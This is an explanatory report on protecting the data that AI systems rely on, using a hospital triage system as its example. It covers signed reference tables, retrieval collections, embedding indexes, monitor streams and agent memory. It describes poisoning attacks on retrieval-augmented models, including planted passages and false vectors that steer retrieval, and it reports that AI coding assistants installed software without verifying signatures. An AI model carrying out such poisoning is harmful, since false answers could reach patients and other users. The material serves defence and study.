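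Once the system is in use, the hospital should put its dose table first, because it controls the table and does not control the supplier's training data. A false dose is in some ways less worrying than a backdoor in the model. It affects only the patients who need that drug, and restoring a clean table corrects the next answer, whereas a backdoor stays until somebody replaces the model. But patients treated before the table is restored will already have had the wrong dose.

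The right check depends on how the data changes:

| Data | Hospital example | How it changes | Practical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference table | Drug doses | Pharmacists replace it every week | Verify a signed snapshot when loading it |
| Document collection | Treatment guidelines | Software rebuilds it from source files | Verify each passage when reading it, and scan the whole collection regularly |
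| Stream | Readings from bedside monitors | New records arrive every second | Put a MAC or signature and a sequence number on every record |
| Agent memory | An AI agent's notes on earlier cases | The agent adds to it while working | Have a separate service sign each note and record its origin |

### Reference tables

The triage server should take these steps before a new dose table comes into effect:

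1. Read the table and its manifest into memory.
2. Verify the manifest's signature with the chief pharmacist's public key.
3. Check that the version number is higher than the last one accepted and that the manifest has not expired.
4. Hash the copy of the table in memory and compare the digest with the manifest.
5. Load the table from that same copy, replacing the old one in a single step.

If a check fails, the server alerts the pharmacy and keeps using the old table until it expires. Loading the same bytes it has just hashed prevents tampering between the check and the use.

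These checks take very little time. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) timed them on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Verifying a package of 950 text passages and their search index took about 4.5 milliseconds. They also tried nine attacks. A program that checked only the signature and hashes stopped three of them and accepted six: an older package, a reissue of the current version, an expired package, one built for a different search model, and two signed with a revoked key. A program that also checked versions, expiry dates, compatibility and revoked keys stopped all nine and was just as fast.

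The second program's perfect score is unsurprising, since it had a rule for each attack. Its first version mistakenly accepted a signature from any key on its list, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker could therefore sign with a revoked key and pass both checks by naming the current key in the manifest. The corrected program verifies the signature only with the named key.

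*The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026), a design for AI software in mobile networks, protects the version number by signing it together with the manifest.

### Document collections

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The triage system might search 100,000 passages from treatment guidelines, find the three most relevant and add them to the model's prompt. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) points out that this makes the collection part of the model's input, so anyone who can add documents can influence the answers.

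Hashing the whole collection for every question would be too slow, but the system can check the three passages it retrieved. The program that adds a passage to the collection signs the text together with the document's identifier and version. The search program verifies the signature before passing the passage to the model. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the signing key stays in a protected store that only the signing service can use. When the operator changes the key, the old public key remains valid for a while so that existing signatures still pass.

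The system also needs a rule for passages that fail the check. In *TrustRAG* (2026), the search program compares digests of the retrieved documents with a record on a blockchain and abandons the whole answer if they do not match. An attacker could therefore stop the system from answering by damaging a few documents. *VectorSmuggle* recommends withholding only the failed passage, raising an alert and importing the passage again from its source. That keeps the system running, but an attacker could keep a warning about taking a drug in pregnancy out of the answer by damaging the passage that contains it. The triage system should at least notify the nurse when it withholds a passage.

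Checking the retrieved passages cannot reveal a deleted one. If an intruder removes the pregnancy warning, the search returns the next best passages, all with valid signatures. The hospital therefore also needs a signed count and a signed digest of the whole collection, such as a Merkle root. A regular scan should check the full collection against both.

Hospitals that rent such a system may have to build these checks themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offered cryptographic proof of where the documents in a collection came from. Their systems cite sources, but the model generates those citations and nothing protects them from tampering.

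### The search index needs its own digest

A RAG system usually finds passages with an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the passages' vectors in an index and looks for the ones at the smallest angle to the question's vector.

The index determines what the model reads, but a digest of the documents does not cover the index. An attacker who changed only the vectors could make a question about penicillin retrieve a passage about aspirin, while every document still matched its digest. A similar fault can arise by accident if staff replace a guideline and forget to rebuild the index.

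The remedy is a signed manifest containing the digests of the index and its source documents, the version of the embedding model, and the settings used to divide the documents into passages. The server loads the index only if both digests match. This ties the index to one version of the documents, but a dishonest or compromised publisher can still sign false vectors.

To detect false vectors, the hospital has to compute them again from the text. Honest recomputation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because different processors add them in different orders and round differently. A checker might therefore accept any vector within a small angle α of its own. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, show how an attacker can exploit this allowance. Suppose the right passage is at 40° to the question and its closest competitor is at 45°. With an allowance of 8°, the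 attacker can turn the competitor's vector to 37° and put it first. In general, the attack works if

θ_c − θ_g < α

where θ_g is the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ_c is the angle between the question and the closest competitor.

These gaps are small in practice. Across 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages, the median gap was 5.2° with one embedding model. An allowance of 2.6° exposed 25 per cent of the questions to attack, and one of 8.1° exposed 75 per cent. The figures cover only questions for which the right passage originally came first. An attacker might also need a different false vector for each question.

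Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also measured the effect on answers by adding a note with false vectors to the collection. The note stated that the requested information was unavailable. One embedding model needed an allowance of 25.3° to cover the difference between its full-precision and 8-bit versions. With that allowance, correct answers fell from 75 to 39 per cent. With an allowance of 2.6°, the note rarely reached the answering model, and 74 per cent of answers were correct.

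The simplest solution is for the hospital to compute its own vectors and discard the publisher's. With a small embedding model, this took 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages on the Raspberry Pi. But in the earlier study by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, a larger model took 29 minutes for 950 passages. Checking eight passages a second while the system was answering questions slowed the language model by 23 to 31 per cent.

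Many databases save space by replacing a vector's exact numbers with the nearest entries in a fixed list. For these databases, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis have the checker compress its own vectors the same way and require the same entries. The checker accepts a different entry only where its own number is so close to the boundary between two entries that rounding could produce either one, and it then replaces the stored entry with its own. This method accepted every honest vector in their samples. It also caught all 60 false vectors in a test on 57,638 documents, although all 60 had passed a check that allowed some difference in angle, and 15 had put the attacker's document first. Both researchers work for a company that develops software in this field, but they have released their code and data.

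### What a few false passages can do

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on poisoned collections. For an attack to work, the system has to retrieve the false passage and the model has to base its answer on it. They met the first condition by starting each passage with the question itself, and the second by asking GPT-4 to write a text that supported the false answer. They added five such passages per question to a collection of about 2.7 million. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. The system retrieved only five passages for each question, and nearly all of them were false, so the model received little true evidence.

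*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one planted passage per question. The passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. On the same collection, the attack worked for 85 to 97 per cent of the questions, depending on the wording and on which of four GPT models answered.

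Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested one version of the single-passage attack on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions. The attack succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time in an ordinary RAG system, but only 24.4 per cent in a system that let the model work through a much larger set of passages piece by piece. Both rates count only questions that the system answered correctly without the false passage. The system's design matters, but a hospital could not accept false answers to nearly a quarter of the questions an attacker chose.

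Whether an integrity check would have stopped these attacks depends on how the false text got in. The researchers inserted it themselves, so their success rates measure its effect once it is in a collection, not the difficulty of getting it there. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a false web page or work inside the organisation, and Zhang and colleagues also assume sources that anyone can edit. Because these routes are all permitted, the software that builds the collection would download the false passage and sign it with the rest, and every later check would pass. The NSA guidance adds that an attacker can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, and cites an estimate that up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

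Korn also mentions uploads to a shared folder and a compromised upstream source. An integrity check would accept a false passage in an upload if the uploader had permission. It would reject one from the compromised source if the publisher signed its documents and the intruder did not have the key. It would also reject a passage that an intruder wrote directly into the hospital's database.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a poisoned package with a valid signature. They added 150 false passages to their 950 and signed the result with the proper key, and both their checking programs accepted it. The model had answered all 30 target questions correctly before the poisoning. Afterward, it gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

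All of this evidence comes from experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has altered the data of a working AI system. The NSA guidance calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets a viable threat, but it too relies on researchers' demonstrations.

### Continuous streams

A bedside monitor that sends a reading every second never produces a finished file to sign, so each reading needs its own check value. The monitor can compute a MAC with a key *K* that it shares with the triage server:

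*T*ᵢ = MAC( *K*, monitor ‖ bed ‖ *i* ‖ time ‖ reading )

The server recomputes the tag before it uses the reading. Including the bed number prevents an attacker from passing off one patient's readings as another's. The sequence number *i* reveals missing and repeated readings:

| Sequence numbers received | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 101, 102, 103 | Normal operation |
| 101, 102, 104 | Reading 103 is late or missing |
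| 101, 102, 101 | Somebody, or a faulty network, has repeated an old reading |
| 101, 102, then silence | The monitor has stopped, or somebody is blocking it |

Missing readings are hardest to detect when no more readings arrive, because there is no later sequence number to reveal the gap. The monitor should therefore send a count of its readings, with a separate MAC, every minute. The server raises an alarm if the count is higher than the number of readings it has received, or if the count does not arrive on time. The monitor must also save its last sequence number so that it can continue from there after a restart. If it started again at 1, the server would have to reject genuine readings or risk accepting old ones.

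If the hospital may have to prove to a court what the monitor sent, the monitor needs to sign its data, because a MAC can't prove this to outsiders. If the monitor signed one digest per minute of readings instead of every reading, even ML-DSA-65 signatures would total only about 4.8 megabytes a day. The MACs would protect each reading until the next signature.

Every monitor should have its own key. If 500 monitors shared a key, anyone who extracted it from a single discarded monitor could forge readings from all of them.

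*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to the requests that AI models send to outside tools, such as databases. The system signs each request with a timestamp and rejects any that are too old. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, which would be fast enough for a monitor that sends one reading a second. The system rejected more than 98.7 per cent of invalid requests, which is strangely low, because a correct program should reject every expired or repeated request. The design assumes that no attacker can reach the signing key, and it does not cover insiders. It also signs the request rather than the reply, so if the triage system asked a database for a dose this way, the reply would need a separate signature.

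A loose sensor can send meaningless readings that still carry valid tags. The NSA guidance suggests watching for changes in a system's data, and treats gradual changes as probably natural and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This rule would not help much at the bedside, because a patient's heart rate can change abruptly for medical reasons and a careful attacker would make small changes.

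### Attestream

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system of signed records for data that companies sell in regular batches, mainly for training models. A batch might be a day's readings from industrial sensors. The seller first records the digest of each new batch on a blockchain. The buyer downloads a copy and signs that copy's digest. The seller then records the delivery with both parties' signatures and a link to the previous delivery. When the buyer trains a model on the data, it also records the model's digest. If the buyer records nothing within an agreed time, such as a day, the system blocks the next delivery.

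The system is mainly meant to show sellers whether buyers use the data and to trace leaks, so each buyer gets a slightly different copy. In one version, the system shifts the coordinates in the data at random, typically by about 55 metres. In a simulation with 50 buyers and moderate added noise, 40 leaked rows were enough to identify the buyer every time.

The signed digest lets a buyer show that its copy has not changed since delivery, and the links make a missing delivery record visible. But the copies are deliberately different, so a buyer cannot compare its own with the digest of the original batch or with another buyer's copy, and cannot tell whether the seller changed anything else. A hospital that needs exact readings would want the original.

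The system is also too slow and expensive for live data. Oda estimates that a full round of four records costs about $13 on the main Ethereum blockchain and 13 cents on a cheaper network. The lower price is reasonable for a daily batch, but even at that price, a full round for every reading from one bedside monitor would cost about $11,000 a day.

Oda argues unconvincingly that the seller cannot frame a buyer for a leak, because the buyer has signed the digest of its own copy. The seller made that copy and could leak it, and the signed record would prove only that the buyer had received it. Oda acknowledges that buyers can also cheat by recording a meaningless digest in place of the digest of a trained model. The tests used a local test network and simulated buyers, and none included an attempt to alter the data before delivery.

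### Memory that an agent writes

A hospital's AI agent may keep notes between sessions, for example that a patient is allergic to penicillin. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists such memory as a place where an attacker can plant text that persists across sessions. Nobody approves each note, so the hospital has no reference version to compare the notes with.

A separate memory service can still protect the agent's notes. The agent sends each note to the service, which adds the agent's identity, the time, a sequence number and the digests of the documents the agent read in that session. The service signs the result and stores it. When the agent requests its notes, the service verifies the signatures and checks the sequence for gaps. To correct a note, the agent must add a new one, and the old one stays on record. The agent must not have the signing key or direct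 access to the stored notes, or an attacker who took control of the agent could rewrite the patient's history.

This arrangement detects an intruder who edits the notes directly, but not a false note that the agent wrote because it had read a poisoned document, since the agent wrote that note by the permitted route. If staff discover a false guideline, they can use the record of what the agent read to clean up. They can find every note from a session in which the agent read the guideline, and every later note from a session in which the agent read one of those notes. The service has to get the list of documents from the search program's own log, because an agent controlled by an attacker could leave the false guideline out.

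## Public datasets: who publishes hashes, who checks them and how many files still match

The hospital wrote its own test cases and dose table, so it could record their digests before anyone else handled them. Someone who trains or tests a model on a public dataset has to rely on the publisher for reference digests, and many publishers provide none.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are further reasons not to distribute copies. Whoever controls a website can change the image at a listed address without changing the list.

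Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called the resulting attack *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher saw one image at an address and a later user receives another. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and answer requests for the old images. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the publisher's list.

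In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets to find the ones that had expired. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought more:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 (at least) | Hash published at the time of the study |
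|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Of the address and caption only |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual hash of the image |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | None |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | None |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Cryptographic hash of the image |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Cryptographic hash of the image |

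Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to compile the list, and by then 0.1 per cent of the images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

Some attacks work with even smaller percentages than these. Carlini and colleagues picked 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. They replaced the images in their own copy and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60 per cent of the time. A similar attack made a filter for indecent images reject a chosen picture more than 90 per cent of the time.

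Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone still did by buying six expired domains for each dataset. They logged each request and returned a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the listed images on those domains and made few unrelated requests. By this count, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month, and an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets during the study.

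### Hashes that most download programs ignored

A cryptographic hash of every image, published with the list, would stop the attack. The download program would hash each image it received and discard any that did not match. Of the ten datasets, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two small collections of celebrity photographs, had such hashes. Neither publisher supplied a download program, so users relied on other people's scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

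LAION released one version of its data with hashes, but computed them from the text of each image's URL and caption. An attacker could replace the image at that URL and the hash would still match.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The six are CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three other large datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version of the study, had no hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional and works only for datasets that come with hashes, so the researchers overstate its effect when they write that it prevents the attack for anyone who uses the program.

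If an attacker had already replaced an image, a hash added years later would match the replacement. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes only for datasets they had in original or nearly original form.

The publisher could also give different lists to different users, each with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording every address, caption and hash in a public log, like the transparency logs used to detect false certificates.

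### One image in three still matched

Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the CC-3M images from 2018, so they could measure what a strict hash check would do to a real dataset. In 2023 they downloaded the images again from the same addresses and compared the hashes:

| State of the image in 2023 | Images | Share of the original dataset | Share of the images still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% | – |
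| Online, but with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% | 62% |
| Online, with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% | 38% |

A strict check would therefore discard 62 per cent of the surviving images and leave the user with a third of the original dataset.

Nearly all of the 1.8 million changes were probably not malicious. Websites recompress their photographs to save space, crop them or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. If an attacker had controlled 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or 330 images, a strict check would have discarded about 5,500 harmless images for every poisoned one. A mismatch is therefore almost useless as a sign of tampering in this kind of dataset.

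The check still works as a filter, because nobody has replaced the 1.1 million images that match. Those images may be enough for some purposes, but they may also differ from the rest, since sites that never alter their images may be old and unmaintained. A model trained only on them could learn outdated information.

CC-3M is only one dataset, tracked over five years, and its match rate is low because its publisher distributes it as a list of addresses. Files that a repository stores itself match much more often. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) covers 37 public releases of battery measurements, most of them from repositories such as Zenodo and figshare. The hosts published checksums for 5,935 of the 7,209 files and for another 109 files inside archives, and every one matched. Because the checksums came from the same hosts as the files, the matches are good evidence that the downloads were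 intact but weaker evidence that no intruder had altered the files at the source. For public test sets, which are usually small, storing the files is far better than listing addresses.

### A search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out split-view poisoning. They checked every CC-3M domain with more than ten images, looking for any that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release. When they compared the images by visual similarity, they found only one such domain. It belonged to a domain squatter, someone who buys up lapsed names, and returned an advertisement for every image request.

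Comparing cryptographic hashes instead turned up two more domains that fitted the pattern, but both were false alarms. Their registrations had lapsed for a while, but the original owners still held the domains and had only re-encoded the images.

For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had only embeddings of the original images, not the image files, so they compared embeddings. By that measure, 175 million images, or about 43 per cent of the dataset, had changed within about five months of its release. The changed images were on 4.1 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

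The search is reasonable evidence that nobody had poisoned these datasets on a large scale by 2022. It is weaker evidence against small attacks, because the researchers looked at only about one in a thousand of the LAION-400M domains with changed images, and an attacker might need only a few.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A *perceptual hash* is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. A typical program shrinks the image, removes the colour and records the coarse pattern of light and dark as 64 bits. A checker accepts a new image if

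*d*(*h*, *h*′) ≤ *t*

where *h* and *h*′ are the fingerprints of the old and new images, *d* is the number of bits that differ and *t* is the tolerance. A photograph that a website has compressed again will usually pass, and the squatter's advertisement will usually fail. COYO-700M includes fingerprints of this kind.

An attacker can get past the check because perceptual hashes are not collision-resistant. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, but its hash has only 64 bits. The attacker can therefore adjust many pixels of a poisoned image slightly until its hash is close enough to the original's. The attacker can also change the genuine image too little to alter its hash but enough to mislead a model. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

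Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting mismatches. If an image fails the cryptographic check but its perceptual hash is close to the published one, the website most likely re-encoded it. If it fails both checks, the address probably now holds a different picture. A user who needs the missing images could accept the first group, at some risk, and discard the second.

Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype that the security firm released in May 2025, makes a similarity fingerprint of a whole dataset. It uses a method called *MinHash*. The program hashes every record, then applies 400 different hash functions to the results and keeps the smallest value from each. For two datasets *A* and *B*, the probability that any one of these values is the same is

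*P* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap between two datasets is the number of records they share, divided by the number of different records in the two combined. Each record in the combined collection is equally likely to produce the smallest value, and the two datasets' smallest values match only if that record is in both. The share of the 400 values that match therefore estimates the overlap, with an error of about five percentage points. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Datasig estimated the overlap between the training set and half of it at 52.5 per cent, when the true figure is 50.

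Datasig, which Trail of Bits presents as a way to "stop data-borne attacks", would miss most small attacks. If an attacker replaces *m* of *N* records, the overlap with the original is (*N* − *m*) / (*N* + *m*). Replacing 10 of MNIST's 60,000 training images leaves an overlap of 99.97 per cent and an 88 per cent chance that all 400 values in the fingerprint stay the same. A careful attacker could make sure that they do by keeping the images that determine the fingerprint (at most 400) and checking that no replacement produces a smaller value.

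Datasig also cannot allow for innocent changes to individual images, because it counts only identical records as shared. If it hashed the image files in CC-3M, the 2018 and 2023 downloads would share 1.1 million of 5.1 million distinct files, an overlap of 22 per cent. It is better suited to another task that Trail of Bits describes, which is checking, without storing the training data, whether two models used largely the same data. If one dataset turned out to be poisoned, this could help identify other models at risk.

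### What dataset hosts publish now

The most promising place for dataset hashes is Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. The example in *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the format, already included SHA-256 values. MLCommons' Croissant documentation lists fields for each file's name, address, size and checksum, which may be SHA-256 or MD5. A complete Croissant file could therefore serve as most of a manifest, though the publisher would still have to sign it.

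MLCommons published version 1.1 of its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) in January. The new version adds machine-readable provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it (MLCommons, 2026). According to a summary by Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, the specification also covers datasets that change continuously, including how to manage their checksums. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, lists Common Crawl, which publishes huge snapshots of the web, among the new adopters.

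*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets now have Croissant descriptions. The AI conference NeurIPS requires one with every submission to its dataset tracks. But many of these descriptions contain no useful hashes. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the largest hosts, and inspected the descriptions that the sites generated. Hugging Face's had a placeholder link instead of a checksum, and Kaggle's had one MD5 checksum for the whole archive. MD5 still protects against outsiders but not against a dishonest uploader, and a user has to download the whole archive to check any part of it.

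Al Attrach and colleagues developed Croissant Baker, a program that runs on the publisher's own computer and records a SHA-256 digest for every file. It described a 9.9-gigabyte collection of hospital records in 13 seconds, so computing time is not a good reason to leave out the hashes. They also showed that a standard validation program detected a removed file, a renamed file and a renamed column. They report no test of changing a value inside a file, such as a label, which is the change an attacker would be most likely to make.

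Hugging Face stores checksums, even though its Croissant descriptions omitted them. Its command *hf cache verify* compares files on a user's computer with the site's checksums. It also finds files missing from either the computer or the site, according to the Hugging Face (2025) discussion of the proposed code. This is a good way to find a damaged disk, but it would not reveal a change made through the publisher's account, because the site would then have a new checksum for the new file.

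Users can protect themselves from such changes by recording which version they used. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the download program fetches the latest version of a dataset unless the user specifies another. The user can do so by a name, such as "v1.1", or by a *commit hash*, an identifier computed from the dataset's contents and history. The commit hash is safer because a publisher, or an intruder with the publisher's password, can make a name point to a different version. If the hospital used the default setting to test two suppliers' models on a public benchmark a month apart, it might give them different questions without noticing.

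### How often publishers sign

A checksum from the host does not show who made the file, so a user who wants to rule out a stolen account or a dishonest host needs the publisher's signature. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on four sites that distribute software or AI models. These are the figures for 2023:

| Site | Contents | Signed | Signatures that were valid | Validly signed share of everything |
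|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java software | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Packaged applications | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Python software | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues found that publishers on Hugging Face signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to models. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes. Each signature covers a single change, not the whole model, so a publisher can mix signed and unsigned changes. The count excludes datasets, whose changes the site records with the same system.

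The low validity rate on Hugging Face may be partly due to genuine signatures that the site could not match to a key. The site does not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on whether it displayed a signature as verified. Without those keys, ordinary users also have to trust the site's verification.

On Maven Central and PyPI, where the researchers could see why signatures failed, key problems caused more than 99 per cent of the failures. Publishers had let keys expire, revoked them or never made them available. As with the images in CC-3M, a failed check nearly always reflected poor maintenance.

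Each site's rules seem to affect signing more than publishers' awareness of the danger does. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI made signing less prominent in 2018, and its signing rate fell. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing at any of the sites. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its tool handles the signing and prevents uploads of bad signatures. Outside Maven Central, publishers who had signed a package once were about 40 times as likely as others to sign its later versions.

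Four sites are too few to prove what caused these differences, but the gap between 97 per cent and 1 per cent or less is hard to explain without the signing requirement. A dataset host that wants signatures should probably require them and supply a tool that manages the keys.

More recent figures for scientific software are also low. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) cites an earlier survey by Shan that found signed releases in only 2 of 30 projects for supercomputers and quantum computers.

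### How often users check

Most of the evidence about users concerns software downloads, not datasets. Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,000 internet users in the United States for *Towards Usable Checksums*. Of these, 71 per cent downloaded programs from places where somebody could have tampered with them, but only 1.7 per cent checked that the files were intact. When asked what they would do if they saw a checksum on a download page, 5.2 per cent said they would use it to verify the file.

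People who do check often make mistakes. Cherubini and colleagues asked 40 participants to compare checksums by eye. On one page the checksum was wrong but resembled the right one, and more than a third of the participants missed the difference. Eye tracking showed that participants paid most attention to the first few digits. This makes an attack much easier, because matching only the first ten hexadecimal digits takes about 2^40 tries, which a computer making a billion tries a second could complete in 18 minutes.

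In *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification*, the same group (Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues, 2020) later followed 134 people for four months. Of these participants, 88.6 per cent did not notice checksums, did not understand them or did not know how to use them. They had little chance to learn, since at most 0.02 per cent of the download pages they visited provided a checksum. A browser extension that compared checksums automatically greatly reduced errors.

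Developers who download datasets are more expert than the general public, so these percentages probably understate how often they check hashes. But programmers wrote the download scripts for PubFig and FaceScrub, and five out of six of those scripts could not verify the hashes that the publishers had provided.

AI agents now do much of this downloading, and they seem no more careful. Shan asked AI coding assistants to install copies of six scientific software projects. Some copies had a valid signature or another record of origin, some had a signature from the wrong person, and some had nothing. In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened such a record only nine times before installing, and they never ran a command to verify one. Three more capable models didn't run a verification command either in a further 216 trials.

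The assistants were not told to check anything, so the experiment measured their default behavior, not their ability to verify a signature. In half of the set-ups, the program running the assistant asked for approval before each command, but this did not lead to any verification. Shan concludes that this program must do the checking. For a dataset, that would be the program that loads the data, whether a person or an agent started it.

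## Authorised changes: telling a correction from tampering

A different digest shows that the hospital's dose table has changed, but not whether a pharmacist corrected a dose or an intruder falsified one. Comparing the old and new tables line by line doesn't show this either. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), a study of tests in which AI agents have to apply written rules, describes a real example. The maintainers of a banking test raised one reference refund from $8 to $14.50 because the old figure had left out a free cash-machine allowance. Comparing the files would have shown the new figure but not the reason for it.

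To recognise an authorised revision, the checker therefore needs a record from outside the data that an entitled person approved this particular change.

### How a routine update can absorb an attack

Administrators of Unix computers faced this problem in the early 1990s. In November 1992, Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a program that checks a computer's files for changes. They wrote it after repeated break-ins on the internet (Kim and Spafford, 1993, *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*). Tripwire first records a hash and other details of each file in a *baseline* database, preferably on a read-only disk. On later runs, it hashes the files again and lists any added, deleted or changed files.

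Most changes on a working computer are legitimate. Kim and Spafford (1994) write in *Experiences with Tripwire* that a daily report of 300 lines per machine would be "self-defeating" because no administrator could keep up with it. Tripwire therefore lets administrators exempt the changes they expect. For a growing log file, it can ignore a new digest and a larger size but still report a new owner or a smaller size. An intruder could exploit this by rewriting old entries and leaving the file longer than before. A consistency proof from a Merkle tree would expose the rewriting.

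For other legitimate changes, the administrator has to update the baseline. Red Hat's *Updating the Tripwire Database* tells administrators to first work out whether a reported change is a security breach or an authorised modification. If it is authorised, they update the database so that Tripwire stops reporting it.

This update can accept tampered files as legitimate, because Tripwire records whatever is on the disk at that moment. The administrator can name the files or directories to update, or review each change and accept or reject it. If she updates a whole directory after installing new software, she also accepts any change an intruder has made to another file there. An older tool, crc_check, was worse because changing one entry meant regenerating the entire database.

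The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose an intruder falsifies a dose on Sunday night. On Monday the pharmacists correct 12 other doses, save the table and record its new digest. That digest covers the false dose as well as the 12 corrections, so no later check against it will detect the false dose.

The hospital can avoid this by applying the 12 approved changes to the last approved version and making the reference digest from the result, never from the working copy. The working copy will then fail the comparison because of the thirteenth change.

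By 1994, several thousand sites were using Tripwire, and Kim and Spafford had reports of at least seven cases in which it had caught intruders. In at least two of them, the intruders had replaced many system programs. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody had counted the attacks that Tripwire missed or those whose changes administrators accepted by mistake.

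### One true alarm in 10,400

An alarm becomes less useful as more legitimate changes set it off. Suppose hospital staff make 200 legitimate changes a week to the dose table and treatment guidelines, and an attacker makes one change a year. If every change causes a mismatch, there are about 10,400 false alarms for each true one.

Signed revisions reduce the number. When a program finds a mismatch, it looks for a signed record of exactly that change and raises an alarm only if there is none. If *a* is the number of attacks a year, *h* the number of honest changes and *s* the share of honest changes with a signed record, the probability that an alarm is an attack is

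*P* = *a* / (*a* + *h*(1 − *s*))

If 99 per cent of honest changes have signed records, the remaining 104 a year still raise alarms, so one alarm in 105 is the attack. The table also gives the time needed to investigate every alarm, at ten minutes each.

| Honest changes with a signed record | Alarms a year | Alarms that are attacks | Time to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,401 | 1 in 10,401 | 1,734 hours |
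| 90% | 1,041 | 1 in 1,041 | 174 hours |
| 99% | 105 | 1 in 105 | 18 hours |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1 in 11 | 2 hours |

Without signed records, one employee would have to investigate alarms full-time and could expect to find one attack a year. When 99 per cent of authorised changes have signed records, there are only two alarms a week, few enough to investigate each one properly. The hospital uses the same hash function in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from better record-keeping.

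The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot get a signed record for the false change. If half of all attackers could, because they were insiders or had stolen a key, half of the attacks would raise no alarm, and better records of honest changes would not help detect them.

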